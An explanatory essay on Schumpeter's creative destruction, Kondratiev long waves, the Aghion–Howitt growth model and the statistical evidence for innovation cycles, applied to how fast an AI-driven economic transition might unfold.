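# Creative destruction, long economic waves and the speed of an AI transition

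## Schumpeter, long waves and what would count as a sudden transition

Creative destruction is the process by which new products, methods and firms displace old ones, so that growth and loss come from the same events. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter made the term famous in 1942. A long wave, or Kondratiev wave, is a proposed alternation of faster and slower economic growth lasting about 40 to 60 years, and it is much more contested than creative destruction. Schumpeter linked the two ideas, as have many of his successors. In their view, a major technology starts in a few industries and needs around half a century to reshape the whole economy.

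If artificial intelligence follows this half-century pattern, people and governments have decades to adjust, though probably not comfortable ones. If the waves are an illusion, or if AI lacks whatever made steam and electricity slow, the pattern is a poor guide to how long the AI transition will take.

### Kondratiev's waves

The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev was trying to explain the slump that followed the First World War. Garvy's *Kondratieff, N. D* dates the first sketch of his theory to a book of 1922 and the main paper to 1925; an English translation came out in 1935. Kondratiev thought the slump was so severe because it fell at a turning point in a much longer movement. According to Day's *The Theory of Long Waves*, capitalism expanded from 1789 to 1809 and then more or less stagnated until 1849. It expanded again until 1873 and declined until 1896, and a third expansion ran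 from 1896 to 1920. These dates give one wave of 60 years, a second of 47, and the first half of a third.

The survey *Long-Wave Economic Cycles* describes how Kondratiev identified long waves. He collected figures for the United States, England, France and Germany between 1790 and 1920, covering wholesale prices, interest rates, coal, pig iron and lead. He removed the long-run trend from each series, then took nine-year averages to smooth out the ordinary business cycle. The resulting series rose and fell in cycles of roughly 48 to 60 years.

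Kondratiev also thought that the long wave itself caused events that look like shocks from outside the economy, such as wars, gold discoveries, new countries entering world trade and changes in technology. For example, he thought inventions pile up during the long downswing and businesses put them to use on a large scale once the next upswing begins. Few of his contemporaries were persuaded. Western critics thought the evidence too thin to show a regular cycle, a point still debated, while Soviet economists disliked the word "cycle" because it implied that capitalism would keep renewing itself.

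### Schumpeter's three books

In *The Theory of Economic Development*, published in German in 1912 and in English in 1934, Schumpeter imagined an economy that repeats itself year after year and asked what could break the routine. He thought growth in population and savings could not, because businesses adapt to it in small steps. A small shop can grow into a department store that way, but however many mail coaches you add, he wrote, "you will never get a railway thereby". He reserved the word "development" for jumps like the one from mail coaches to railways that arise from within the economy.

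The jumps come from new combinations, his term for new ways of putting labour and materials together. He listed five cases: a new good (or a new quality of an old one), a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply, and a new organisation of an industry, such as the creation or breaking of a monopoly. None of them requires a scientific discovery. He called anyone who carries out a new combination an entrepreneur.

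New combinations usually arrive in new firms that grow alongside the old ones. Stagecoach owners, for example, generally did not build railways. The new firms must draw labour and materials away from existing uses, usually with the help of credit, so from the start some people's gains come with losses for others. Schumpeter expected an exception where a few large companies dominate, because the same firm may own both the old method and the new. He thought this difference was large enough to separate two epochs in the history of capitalism.

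*Business Cycles* (1939) added the waves to Schumpeter's theory. In *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, Kuznets (1940) summarised the theory as treating cycles as pulsations in the rate of economic evolution. Innovations come in bunches because the first entrepreneurs to succeed make it easier for others to imitate them, and each bunch sets off a boom followed by a long period in which the economy absorbs the changes. Schumpeter nested three cycles inside one another, lasting three to four years, nine to ten years and, for Kondratiev's cycle, 54 to 60 years. Kuznets accepted that steam or electricity might arrive in such a discontinuous way, but he saw no satisfactory reason why fifty-year swings should recur.

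Schumpeter gave "creative destruction" its classic statement three years later, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. He complained that economists studied how firms compete on price while their goods and methods stay the same. He argued that the competition that counts comes from new goods or technologies, which strike existing firms at their "foundations and their very lives". In retail, for example, a neighbourhood shopkeeper has far less to fear from another shop of the same type than from the department store, the mail-order house and the supermarket.

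Very little of the wave theory survives in Schumpeter's 1942 book, according to Burlamaqui (2025) in *Creative Destruction Meets Financial Instability*, a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute. Burlamaqui criticizes the two earlier books for starting with an economy in equilibrium, letting innovation disrupt it, and then bringing it to rest at a new equilibrium without explaining how it gets there. On this reading, Schumpeter drops both the equilibrium and the scheme of nested cycles in 1942. Industrial revolutions still follow one another, but at no fixed interval.

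Burlamaqui's reading seems overstated as an account of what Schumpeter believed in 1942. A few pages before the book's chapter on creative destruction, Schumpeter wrote that long waves reveal the mechanism of capitalism "better than anything else". He dated three of them (from the late 1780s to the early 1840s, from the 1840s to 1897, and one that peaked around 1911) and credited Kondratiev in a footnote. In a footnote to the chapter itself, he conceded that the revolutions come in "discrete rushes" with quieter spells between.

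Logically, though, creative destruction can be separated from long waves. The account of how a supermarket ruins a corner shop does not require such innovations to arrive every fifty years. A reader can accept creative destruction and reject the waves entirely, which is a step further than Burlamaqui goes. This matters for the speed of an AI transition because only the wave theory includes a timetable. Schumpeter said that creative destruction should be judged over decades or centuries, but he was advising on how to appraise capitalism, not setting a minimum time for an innovation to spread. He also remarked that the upheavals are severe in proportion to the speed of the advance. If he is right, a fast transition is possible and would cause more severe upheaval.

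From the 1980s onward, Christopher Freeman, a British economist of innovation, and Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar who worked with him, revived the idea of the long wave, but described it in terms of technology and institutions rather than growth rates. Perez calls the spread of one technological revolution through the economy and society a surge, and divides it into phases. Freeman's co-author on the book *As Time Goes By* gives the reason for the change in an essay for BBVA OpenMind: national totals hide as much as they reveal, and what matters is the successive remaking of the economy's structure. However, a surge is harder to date or disprove than a swing in output.

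The related concept of a general-purpose technology does not depend on long waves. Such a technology is useful across most sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Nuclear weapons changed warfare permanently but do not qualify, because their effects stayed within a few domains. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) matches general-purpose technologies to five technological revolutions, starting in 1770, 1825, 1860, 1930 and 1980. The gaps between those dates range from 35 to 70 years, so "half a century" is at best an average.

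### Three clocks

People who disagree about whether AI will transform society suddenly are often timing different things. It helps to time three changes separately: capability (what the best AI systems can do), use (how many people and firms have taken up AI, and how much of their work they do with it), and output (what the economy produces).

Gains in AI capability, adoption and total output can come years apart. An AI system might be able to prepare a company's accounts on the day of its release, but accountants could still take years to hand the work over because of liability, habit or messy company records. Total output will rise only once the people whose time it saves are doing something else of value. A sudden transition is a change that reaches most sectors within a few years, and any claim that one is coming ought to specify whether it means a change in capability, adoption or output.

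Output is the easiest of the three to quantify. Growth is usually called explosive when world output rises by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at the recent rate.

| Annual growth of world output | Time to double | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | Roughly the recent rate |
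| 19% | 4 years | Christiano's marker for a slow takeoff |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | The event that has to come second in Christiano's test |

The test in the table comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. "Takeoff" is the field's word for the change from AI having a small influence on the world to AI having an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) described a long-running dispute over whether takeoff would look like a breakthrough inside one small group or a continuous acceleration. He proposed settling the dispute by the order of two events. AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, quotes his proposal in full. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes with no four-year doubling before it.

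"Slow" is an odd name for a takeoff that lasts a few years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* supplied the common usage, reserved the word for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, and would call this one "moderate". Christiano expects the four-year doubling to come first because he thinks weaker AI systems will come before stronger ones. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says he and his opponents disagree mainly about the period before anyone builds extremely powerful AI. He expects lesser systems to have radically changed the world by then, and his opponents do not.

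A slow takeoff could also be hard to recognise while it was happening. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI can do everything that people do, world output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the economy first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. Output therefore very nearly doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet yearly growth due to AI starts at about 2%, which is less than ordinary growth adds, and then rises to about 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in the following four years.

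The dividing line is roughly a tripling of AI output each year. If AI output multiplies by *r* each year (with *r* above 2), the first year in which total output doubles begins when AI output equals 1/(*r* − 2) times human output. Total output is then (*r* − 1)/(*r* − 2) times the human level, which is at least 2 only if *r* is 3 or less. If *r* is higher, the one-year doubling begins before total output has reached twice the human level. The model is crude because it assumes that AI can replace people in every task, and relaxing that assumption would change the numbers a lot.

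There are two reasons not to time a transition by output alone. First, an AI system, or whoever controls it, might gain a decisive military or political advantage well before growth picks up. Second, output statistics miss some changes. Schumpeter noted in 1942 that a production index cannot adequately measure the difference between a car of 1900 and a car of 1940, and that it may leave out entirely new goods. If AI mostly brings better or new services, measured output could understate the change for some time.

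Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose a measure of AI's impact that does not depend on growth rates. They ask whether a change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group with the knowledge and resources to try could undo it, and how broad and extreme it is. At the lowest level, "narrowly transformative" AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of such a change is a general rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI would shift the basic measures of human welfare and progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

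These levels rank changes by size, not speed. Electricity is at the middle level even though it took decades to have that effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could have an effect of that size in much less time, because it can build on information technology that already exists. They present this as plausible but give no data for it. They also argue that clusters of technologies have produced radical transformations, but that no single technology has clearly done so by itself. AI, however, may be less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. If so, one line of research could produce the bunching that Schumpeter attributed to many entrepreneurs and many inventions.

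### Two forecasts

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* popularised the forecast that AI will spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Capabilities may improve quickly, but firms still have to reorganise, workers have to retrain, and courts and regulators have to catch up. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, leans towards this view for most uses of AI, while taking the extreme risks seriously. He notes that societies eventually absorbed even printing and the industrial revolution into new institutions, and suggests checking whether labour markets, education and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Many serious forecasts fall in the wide gap between these two outcomes.

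The opposing forecast is that AI will transform most sectors within a few years. Its supporters expect AI to take over much of the work of improving AI, and to replace human labour so widely that the old obstacles to adoption matter less. Some expect hardly any warning in the growth figures. Christiano's slow takeoff also belongs in this camp, despite its name, because it involves world output doubling in four years, which has never happened.

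## How creative destruction generates growth

Economists took half a century to turn Schumpeter's description of creative destruction into equations they could test. The French economist Philippe Aghion and the Canadian economist Peter Howitt began work on a model when they met at MIT in the late 1980s, and published it in 1992. The model won them half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. The other half went to Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who studied the conditions needed for growth to last (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth*, 2025).

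In Brown University's *Q&A with Peter Howitt* (2025), Howitt says he and Philippe Aghion wanted a model precise enough to measure things such as how much growth rises when research pays better. The model also helps in thinking about speed, because one can raise the rate of innovation and see what else has to change.

### The race for the next improvement

*What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013) sets out a simple version of the theory. The economy makes one final good from one input, such as a machine part. Of its *L* workers, *y* make the input, one unit each, and the other *n* do research, so *L* = *y* + *n*. Output is *Y* = *Ay*ᵅ, where *A* is the quality of the input and *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the output added by each extra unit of input falls.

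An innovation is a better version of the input. It multiplies *A* by *γ*, so *γ* = 1.2 means an improvement of 20%. The new version costs no more to make than the old one, so its inventor takes the whole market and the previous producer goes out of business. Innovations arrive at random. If each researcher makes *λ* innovations a year on average, *n* researchers together make *λn*.

The winner of this race earns a monopoly profit of *π* a year until the next winner comes along. That makes an innovation worth

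*V* = *π* / (*r* + *λn*)

where *r* is the interest rate. The formula comes from comparing the monopoly with money in the bank. Over a short period the owner collects profit at the rate *π*, but runs a risk, at the rate *λn*, of losing the entire value *V*. On balance this has to match the interest that *V* would earn elsewhere, so *rV* = *π* − *λnV*, which rearranges to the formula above. A monopoly that lasted for ever would be worth *π*/*r*. The risk of displacement lowers its value just as a higher interest rate would.

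Workers can choose between production and research, and some will do each only if the two pay equally well. A production worker earns the wage *w*. A researcher earns nothing without an innovation, but makes *λ* of them a year on average, each worth *V*. So

*w* = *λV*

where *V* is the value of the next innovation, not the current one. If research paid better than this, more people would take it up, rivals would displace each winner sooner, and *V* would fall until the two sides matched.

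Each innovation multiplies output by *γ*, which adds ln *γ* (the natural logarithm of *γ*) to the logarithm of output. With *λn* innovations a year, average growth is

*g* = *λn* · ln *γ*

Aghion and colleagues then solve for the number of researchers:

*n* = (*kγL* − *r*/*λ*) / (1 + *kγ*)

Here *k* = (1 − *α*)/*α* is the monopolist's profit divided by its wage bill. More people do research when the population is larger, when each improvement is bigger or when researchers are more productive. Fewer do it when the interest rate is higher, because the profits come later, or when buyers are more sensitive to price, because the monopoly then earns less.

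Incumbents do no research in this version because they would gain less from an innovation than outsiders would. An outsider who innovates gains all of *V*, while an incumbent would only replace its present monopoly with a better one. The growth rate in an unregulated market is not necessarily the best one. Each innovation gives later researchers a better starting point, which earns the inventor nothing, and destroys the previous incumbent's profit, a loss the inventor ignores. There is too little research if the first effect is larger, and too much if the second is.

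### A worked example

Suppose *λn* is 0.1, so that an innovation arrives every ten years on average, and *γ* is 1.2. Since ln 1.2 is about 0.18, growth averages 1.8% a year, and the typical incumbent lasts ten years. If the arrival rate triples, growth rises to about 5.5% and incumbents last a little over three years. Growth and the rate at which incumbents lose their monopolies are both proportional to *λn*, so for improvements of a given size, faster growth means that incumbents are replaced sooner.

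| Innovations a year (*λn*) | Size of each improvement (*γ*) | Average growth (*g*) | Average life of an incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.8% | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.5% | 3.3 years |
| 1.44 | 1.2 | 26% | 8 months |
| 0.1 | 13.8 | 26% | 10 years |

The last two rows show what explosive growth of 30% a year (a continuous rate of 26%) would take. Either a new monopolist replaces the old one every eight months, or incumbents still hold their monopolies for ten years but each innovation makes the economy almost fourteen times as productive.

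Faster turnover also makes each innovation less valuable. At an interest rate of 10%, an innovation is worth five years' profit when *λn* is 0.1, but two and a half years' profit when *λn* is 0.3. Whether research can continue at the faster pace depends on what caused the speed-up. If the economy had three times as many researchers, with the wage and the yearly profit unchanged, the expected return to each researcher, *λV*, would halve, and many would go back to production. If instead each researcher became three times as productive, *V* would still halve but *λ* would triple, so research would pay 50% better than before and attract more people.

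The equations put no upper limit on *λ*, so the basic model has no built-in speed limit, but it leaves out most of the things that might impose one. In the model, all producers of the final good switch to a new input as soon as it exists, so capability, use and output jump at the same time. It also assumes that research never gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Aghion partly defended that assumption in a lecture described in LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026), saying that ideas are getting harder to find within each field "but not overall".

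### Steady growth, and how to get a slump

Average growth in the basic model is constant. Output jumps with each innovation and stays flat in between, and the chance of a jump in the next year doesn't depend on when the last one came. With *λn* at 0.1, about one gap between innovations in seven lasts more than twenty years, and about one in ten lasts less than a year. Innovations might well appear to come in clusters separated by lulls, but these would arise only by chance and have no regular length. Output would also never fall. Creative destruction by itself therefore produces neither Kondratiev's waves nor their slumps.

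In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994) added general-purpose technologies to a growth model and showed that they can cause slumps. In the model, such a technology is of little use at first because it needs new complementary inputs, as a dynamo needs electric motors. Firms switch to it only once enough of these inputs exist. Until then, workers move from production to developing them, so output grows slowly or even falls before strong growth begins.

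Aghion and colleagues simplify this to a technology that needs only one complement. In phase one, *n* people search for the complement while everyone else keeps producing with the old technology. Once they find it, phase two begins, the searchers return to production and output jumps. Phase two lasts until somebody working with the present general-purpose technology discovers another by chance, which happens at an average rate of *μ* a year. A full cycle takes 1/(*λn*) + 1/*μ* years on average, and growth is ln *γ* divided by that length.

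If the search for the complement takes ten years, the next general-purpose technology arrives forty years after that, and each technology multiplies productivity by 2.5, then the cycle lasts fifty years and growth averages 1.8% a year. The fifty-year length follows from the numbers in this example, and the theory is equally compatible with a cycle of fifteen years or two hundred. If the search took one year instead of ten, long-run growth would rise only to 2.2%, because the economy would still wait forty years for the next technology. But the transition to the current technology would take a tenth of the time. How abruptly AI could change the economy therefore depends much more on the time it takes to develop complements than on the length of the whole cycle.

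The slump looks too small to explain much. Because *α* is less than 1, output falls by a smaller percentage than the share of workers who leave production, so a 5% slump requires more than 5% of the workforce to move into research. Aghion and colleagues mention other reasons for a slowdown. Firms put effort into learning, which official statistics do not count as output, and the new technology makes existing equipment obsolete. While a general-purpose technology spreads, they also expect more firms to open and close, share prices to dip, and wage gaps to widen. Helpman and Trajtenberg write only that productivity during electrification, and perhaps computerisation, "may offer supportive evidence" for two phases.

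*Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, a later paper by the same pair, drops the assumption that the whole economy switches at once. Each sector that adopts the technology starts its own two-phase cycle, and a period of sustained growth comes only at the end of the series. Sector-by-sector adoption is closer to Schumpeter's picture of change that starts in a few industries, and it makes the transition longer and more uneven.

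Poor coordination can also delay innovation. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argue that if the makers of a general-purpose technology and its users deal with each other only as buyers and sellers, both will innovate "too little, too late". Each side also finds it hard to forecast what the other will invent. AI developers that build applications themselves, or work closely with their customers, could avoid part of this delay, though less easily in industries they know little about.

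Howitt sees AI as another general-purpose technology, and warns that such technologies can seem for a long time to do most people nothing but harm before they bring benefits. But on the Nobel Prize organisation's podcast *They showed how new technology can drive sustained growth*, he also said there was "no doubt" that AI is moving a lot faster than its predecessors. Both remarks are consistent with the two-phase model, which requires a delay but does not fix its length.

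### Scarce researchers

In the Aghion–Howitt model, research competes with production for a fixed number of people. As *λ* grows, the share of the workforce doing research levels off at *kγ*/(1 + *kγ*), because some people must still make the goods that innovators hope to profit from. AI systems that do research would loosen this constraint, since their number depends on chips and electricity rather than population.

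### Incumbents who block the door

The basic model also assumes that a better product always wins. But the prospect of monopoly profit motivates innovators, and once they have the profit, they can use it to keep the next innovator out. Aghion calls this the contradiction at the heart of the theory in his Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*.

Incumbents have a strong incentive to keep rivals out. In the worked example, an incumbent that could cut the arrival rate of rivals from 0.3 to 0.1 a year would double the value of its monopoly, from two and a half years' profit to five. If incumbents did this throughout the economy, growth would fall by two thirds.

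Blocking also discourages people from trying. Aghion and colleagues show this in a variant of the model where a successful innovator gets into the market only with probability *β*. Would-be entrants put in effort in proportion to *β*, and only a fraction *β* of those who succeed get in, so the rate of successful entry is proportional to *β* squared. Halving the chance of getting in therefore cuts successful entry to a quarter.

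Information technology may be an example of the contradiction. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Alum Wins Economics Nobel Prize*, Aghion credits Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook with raising American growth at first, when they "harnessed the IT revolution so well". A chart in his lecture shows the technological gap between leaders and followers widening from 1980 to 2010. His explanation is that new technology spread less readily from the leaders, so followers fell further behind and leaders became more entrenched.

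In later versions of the model, incumbents also do research, and a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead. Firms that are level with their rivals then respond to more competition by innovating more to get ahead, while firms far behind may give up because catching up has become less profitable. Studies of actual industries tend to find an inverted U, in which more competition raises innovation up to a point and then raises it less or even lowers it. Howitt says the incentive to escape competition outweighs the discouragement to lagging firms in many markets, and concludes that governments should enforce antitrust law more vigorously. Schumpeter thought the opposite, because he saw monopoly profit as the reward that keeps innovation going.

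### Entry and concentration in AI

So far the market for AI models looks more like the basic model of creative destruction than like a market where entry is blocked. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They found that the number of models and of companies making them grew rapidly, driven by open-source entrants, and that the leaders changed often. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar intelligence. In a 2026 version of the paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

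This evidence has limits. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and may do so more often than a typical business. Some of the turnover among models could come from companies replacing their own products, which is innovation but does not displace an incumbent. However, the paper finds turnover among the companies too. The data cover sales of model output but not the chips and data centres behind it, where entry is probably much harder.

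Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models' share of usage stayed below 30% despite their lower prices, so customers must value something that intelligence scores don't measure. They also found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, even though more firms now use several. This habit could partly protect an incumbent from a better or cheaper product.

Despite these figures, Aghion said at LSE that "we have a competition problem in AI" and that competition policy may not adapt. His concern is compatible with the figures, because a handful of companies could keep overtaking one another while nobody else gets near the front. The market would then be both turbulent and concentrated. Because of the escape effect, such a close race should speed up research, at least among the companies in it. Growth would be at risk later if one of them pulled far enough ahead to stop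 worrying about the rest.

The remaining assumption is that people do research for profit, but AI companies do not seem to be maximising profit at present. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, infers from their pricing that they put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit, and notes that the cost of GPT-4-level capability fell by around 90% in sixteen months. Price cuts barely raise revenue in the short run, since Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate is that a 1% cut raises usage by only slightly more than 1%.

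This is a puzzle if *V* = *π*/(*r* + *λn*) is roughly right, because low profits and fast turnover should both make an innovation worth little. Investors may expect the market to become so large that even a short lead will be profitable, which is consistent with continued rapid innovation. Or they may expect the turnover to stop, leaving one or two companies with lasting monopolies, which is the outcome Aghion warns about. Motives other than profit may also matter, and Howitt points out that universities and government agencies do some of the research behind growth.

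Competition also matters in the industries that buy AI. Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Econ Nobel Prize Lecture* (2026) describes a Paris lecture in which Aghion treated competition as a condition for new technologies to spread, as well as a spur to invent them. An accounting firm that faces no new rivals can adopt AI slowly, however fast the models improve. Aghion told the LSE audience that new firms keep entering the market in the United States, while "in Europe, you have the same incumbents". If that is right, AI could transform the same industry at quite different speeds in the United States and Europe, even where firms can buy the same models.

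## Whether long waves exist and what they can predict

Theories of creative destruction are compatible with waves of any length, or none, so evidence for fifty-year waves has to come from the historical record. That record is too short to contain five such waves, since Kondratiev's figures begin in the 1780s.

### What a long-wave theory has to explain

In his 1940 review of Schumpeter's *Business Cycles*, Kuznets objected that Schumpeter had found long waves in prices but not in production or other measures of real activity, had no evidence that major innovations come in bunches, and gave no convincing reason why they should. Alfred Kleinknecht, who became one of the main defenders of the bunching hypothesis, conceded in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (1987) that Kuznets had been right on all three points. Kuznets also doubted that even bunched innovations would produce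 a wave, because some spread much faster than others and their effects would blur together.

Rosenberg and Frischtak (1986), in *Technological innovation and long waves*, set four requirements for any theory that attributes long waves to innovation. It must show how innovation causes swings in growth. It must explain why the swings last about fifty years rather than ten or a hundred. It must show how innovations that each start in one industry affect the whole economy. Finally, it must show that the waves recur because the end of one helps to bring about the next. Recurrence is probably the hardest to establish. Steam power may well have raised British growth for decades, but it was part of a cycle only if its decline helped to bring on electricity.

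Schumpeter was less committed to a fifty-year cycle than his reputation suggests. *Long Waves*, Silverberg's (2003) survey of the debate, quotes passages from *Business Cycles* in which Schumpeter denies that his model implies a constant period. He wrote that a cycle's length depends on the innovations behind it, the structure of the industries that respond, and the financial conditions and habits of the time. He also said that his scheme of three nested cycles did not follow from the model, but he used it for the rest of the book. Silverberg points out that this makes it hard to know what evidence would have counted against his theory.

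### Waves in prices and in output

Kondratiev's clearest evidence came from prices. By his dating, American wholesale prices peaked in 1814, 1866 and 1920, at intervals of 52 and 54 years. Each peak falls within two years of the end of a major war, so the price wave could be little more than wartime inflation. Kondratiev thought the wave caused the wars, but this is difficult to test with three peaks.

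Hecht (2023), in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, fitted a modern statistical model to sixteen of Kondratiev's series, splitting each into a trend and three cycles (short, medium and long). The long cycle averaged 49.3 years, close to the 47.9 years implied by Kondratiev's own turning points. It appeared in coal, iron and lead as well as in prices, which partly answers Kuznets's first objection.

However, the lengths vary widely between series. Wholesale prices in England, France and the United States give cycles of 56 to 61 years, while English iron and lead production give 39 and 41. The series are probably too short to establish the length of a cycle. The French price series, for example, yields a cycle of 61 years but covers only 68. If the estimates are right, prices and metals were not following the same wave, because waves of 40 and 59 years that started together would be completely out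 of step about sixty years later.

Hecht also estimates a "damping factor" for each series, which measures how much of a wave's height carries over from one year to the next. The average is 0.996, so a typical wave would keep about four fifths of its height after fifty years without any new push. Hecht concludes that the capitalist economy itself generates the wave, rather than outside shocks such as wars. This conclusion seems too strong, because the model assumes a long cycle exists and then measures it, and a swing that happened to repeat once or twice would also look self-sustaining.

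Data from before the industrial revolution are mixed. English wholesale prices from 1661 to 1790 give average cycles of 49 to 58 years, depending on the method, but English wheat prices from 1600 to 1790 give only 32 to 39 years.

The most cited result for output comes from Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel, who reported in 2010 a cycle of 52 to 53 years in world GDP growth between 1870 and 2007. They used spectral analysis, which tests how much of the movement in a series can be attributed to regular waves of each possible length. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves*, which tries an alternative method, notes that spectral analysis requires data without a trend and assumes that cycles have a fixed length. Both conditions are hard to meet when studying long waves. Korotayev and Tsirel's 137 years of data also cover only about two and a half cycles, and the wars and slump of 1914 to 1945,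 followed by the post-war boom, could account for most of one of them.

### Why short records tend to contain cycles

Two or three apparent cycles are weak evidence for long waves. They are not very surprising, because slow swings in economic data are usually larger than fast ones. Output may move a percent or two from its trend within a year, but much further over several decades. The longer a swing lasts, the larger it tends to be, with no particular length at which swings are largest. Statisticians call this pattern a power-law spectrum.

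Silverberg (2005) explains in *When is a Wave a Wave?* that the biggest swing in such data will be the longest one the record can hold, about half the record's length. Economists in the twentieth century had 100 to 150 years of figures, so they were likely to find cycles of fifty years or a little more whether or not a fifty-year mechanism existed. Political scientists with 500 years of data on wars and navies found cycles of over a century. Silverberg reanalysed two of those political datasets and found no cycle length that stood out.

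Hecht's estimates loosely fit this explanation. The long cycles average 55 years in the seven series that run for more than a century and 47 years in the nine shorter series. This comparison is only suggestive, because most of the longer series measure prices, wages or interest rates, which may behave differently from physical output.

Preparing the data can add to the problem. Researchers must remove the trend from a growing series to see a cycle in it, and the cycle they find depends on the trend they choose. Eugen Slutsky, who worked under Kondratiev in Moscow, also showed in the 1920s that smoothing random numbers with a moving average can produce regular-looking waves.

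*A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle* (Modis, 2024) reports a cycle of 54 to 56 years in American energy use, homicides, Atlantic hurricanes, sunspots and the share of Nobel prizes won by women. For British wholesale prices, Modis smooths the series over 27 years and compares it with a 55-year moving average. Subtracting the 55-year average from the smoothed series preserves swings of about 45 to 55 years better than any others, so it would tend to leave waves of roughly that length even in random data. Even then, a regular wave accounts for only 8.3% of the variation in the smoothed prices. Modis admits that the confidence levels throughout are poor by scientific standards.

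Finding a fifty-year wave in 150 years of data should therefore change a sceptic's mind very little, although none of this proves that there is no such wave.

### Whether innovations bunch

Kuznets's second objection concerned innovations rather than growth. In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch claimed that basic innovations, those that create new industries, cluster in depressions. He argued that businesses avoid radical ideas while their old products still make money, and turn to them only when profits collapse. Critics attacked his list of innovations, and the dispute has been partly about such lists ever since. Anyone compiling one has to decide which innovations count as basic and when each occurred. One list may date the steamship from its first commercial success and another from its first Atlantic crossing.

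Kleinknecht tried to reduce this problem by combining three lists, of 133, 158 and 170 innovations, and counting each innovation once for every list that included it. He split the years after 1861 into periods in which he expected many or few innovations, each starting about twelve years before the matching phase of economic growth. One list, for example, has 0.9 innovations a year in 1861–1881, 1.8 in 1881–1901, 0.8 in 1901–1927 and 1.4 in 1927–1962. For the combined list, he judged the differences too large to be due to chance. A separate collection of about 1,000 breakthrough patents gave similar results between 1881 and 1962. Before the middle of the nineteenth century, he found only a steady rise in innovations.

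Kleinknecht wrote that no statistical test could prove that the waves recur, because there had been too few of them. He still ventured a forecast that the 1960s and 1970s would turn out to be poor decades for radical innovation and that a new surge would follow in the 1980s and 1990s. The web and the mobile phone support the second half of the forecast, but the microprocessor, which appeared in 1971, counts against the first.

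Silverberg objects that the statistical tests Kleinknecht used suit measurements that vary smoothly around an average, not small counts such as zero, one or two innovations a year. Dividing the record into good and bad periods may also just pick out lucky and unlucky stretches.

A better baseline is a Poisson process, in which innovations arrive at random and independently at a constant rate, as in the basic Aghion–Howitt model. With an average of one innovation a year, 37% of years would have none and about 8% would have three or more. The variance of the yearly counts (the average squared distance from the mean) would equal the mean. If the variance is higher, the counts are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more from year to year than they would in a Poisson process.

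Overdispersion does not imply a cycle. Suppose that a coin toss each January sets the expected number of innovations for that year at either zero or four. The mean is two a year, the same as with a constant rate of two, but the variance is six instead of two. All the innovations would fall in years with the higher rate, but nobody could predict those years from earlier ones.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, tested several definitions of clustering on a merged list of basic innovations. They compared a Poisson regression, which allows the expected number of innovations to change over time, with a version that also permits overdispersion, meaning more variation around that number than a Poisson model allows. The second version fitted significantly better, even after they allowed for a curved upward trend, so innovations do cluster. But the data supported only the weakest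 of their definitions, because they found no sign that clusters come at regular intervals or that a year with many innovations makes the next more likely to have many.

de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached a different conclusion from the same merged list, which has yearly counts from 1764 to 1976. They tried 66 cycle lengths one at a time, selected the five that fitted best, and then fitted all five together with a rising trend. The cycles last 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years.

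| Cycle length | Reported p-value | p-value multiplied by 66 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.0082 | 0.54 |
| 13 years | 0.112 | above 1 |
| 24 years | 0.0046 | 0.30 |
| 34 years | 0.341 | above 1 |
| 61 years | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

A p-value is the probability of a fit at least this good if the cycle did not exist, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The reported p-values for the 13-year and 34-year cycles don't meet this threshold. The other p-values are too low, because anyone who tries 66 cycle lengths will probably find a few that fit well by luck. Multiplying each p-value by 66 is a crude and rather harsh correction, and it leaves only the 61-year cycle below 0.05.

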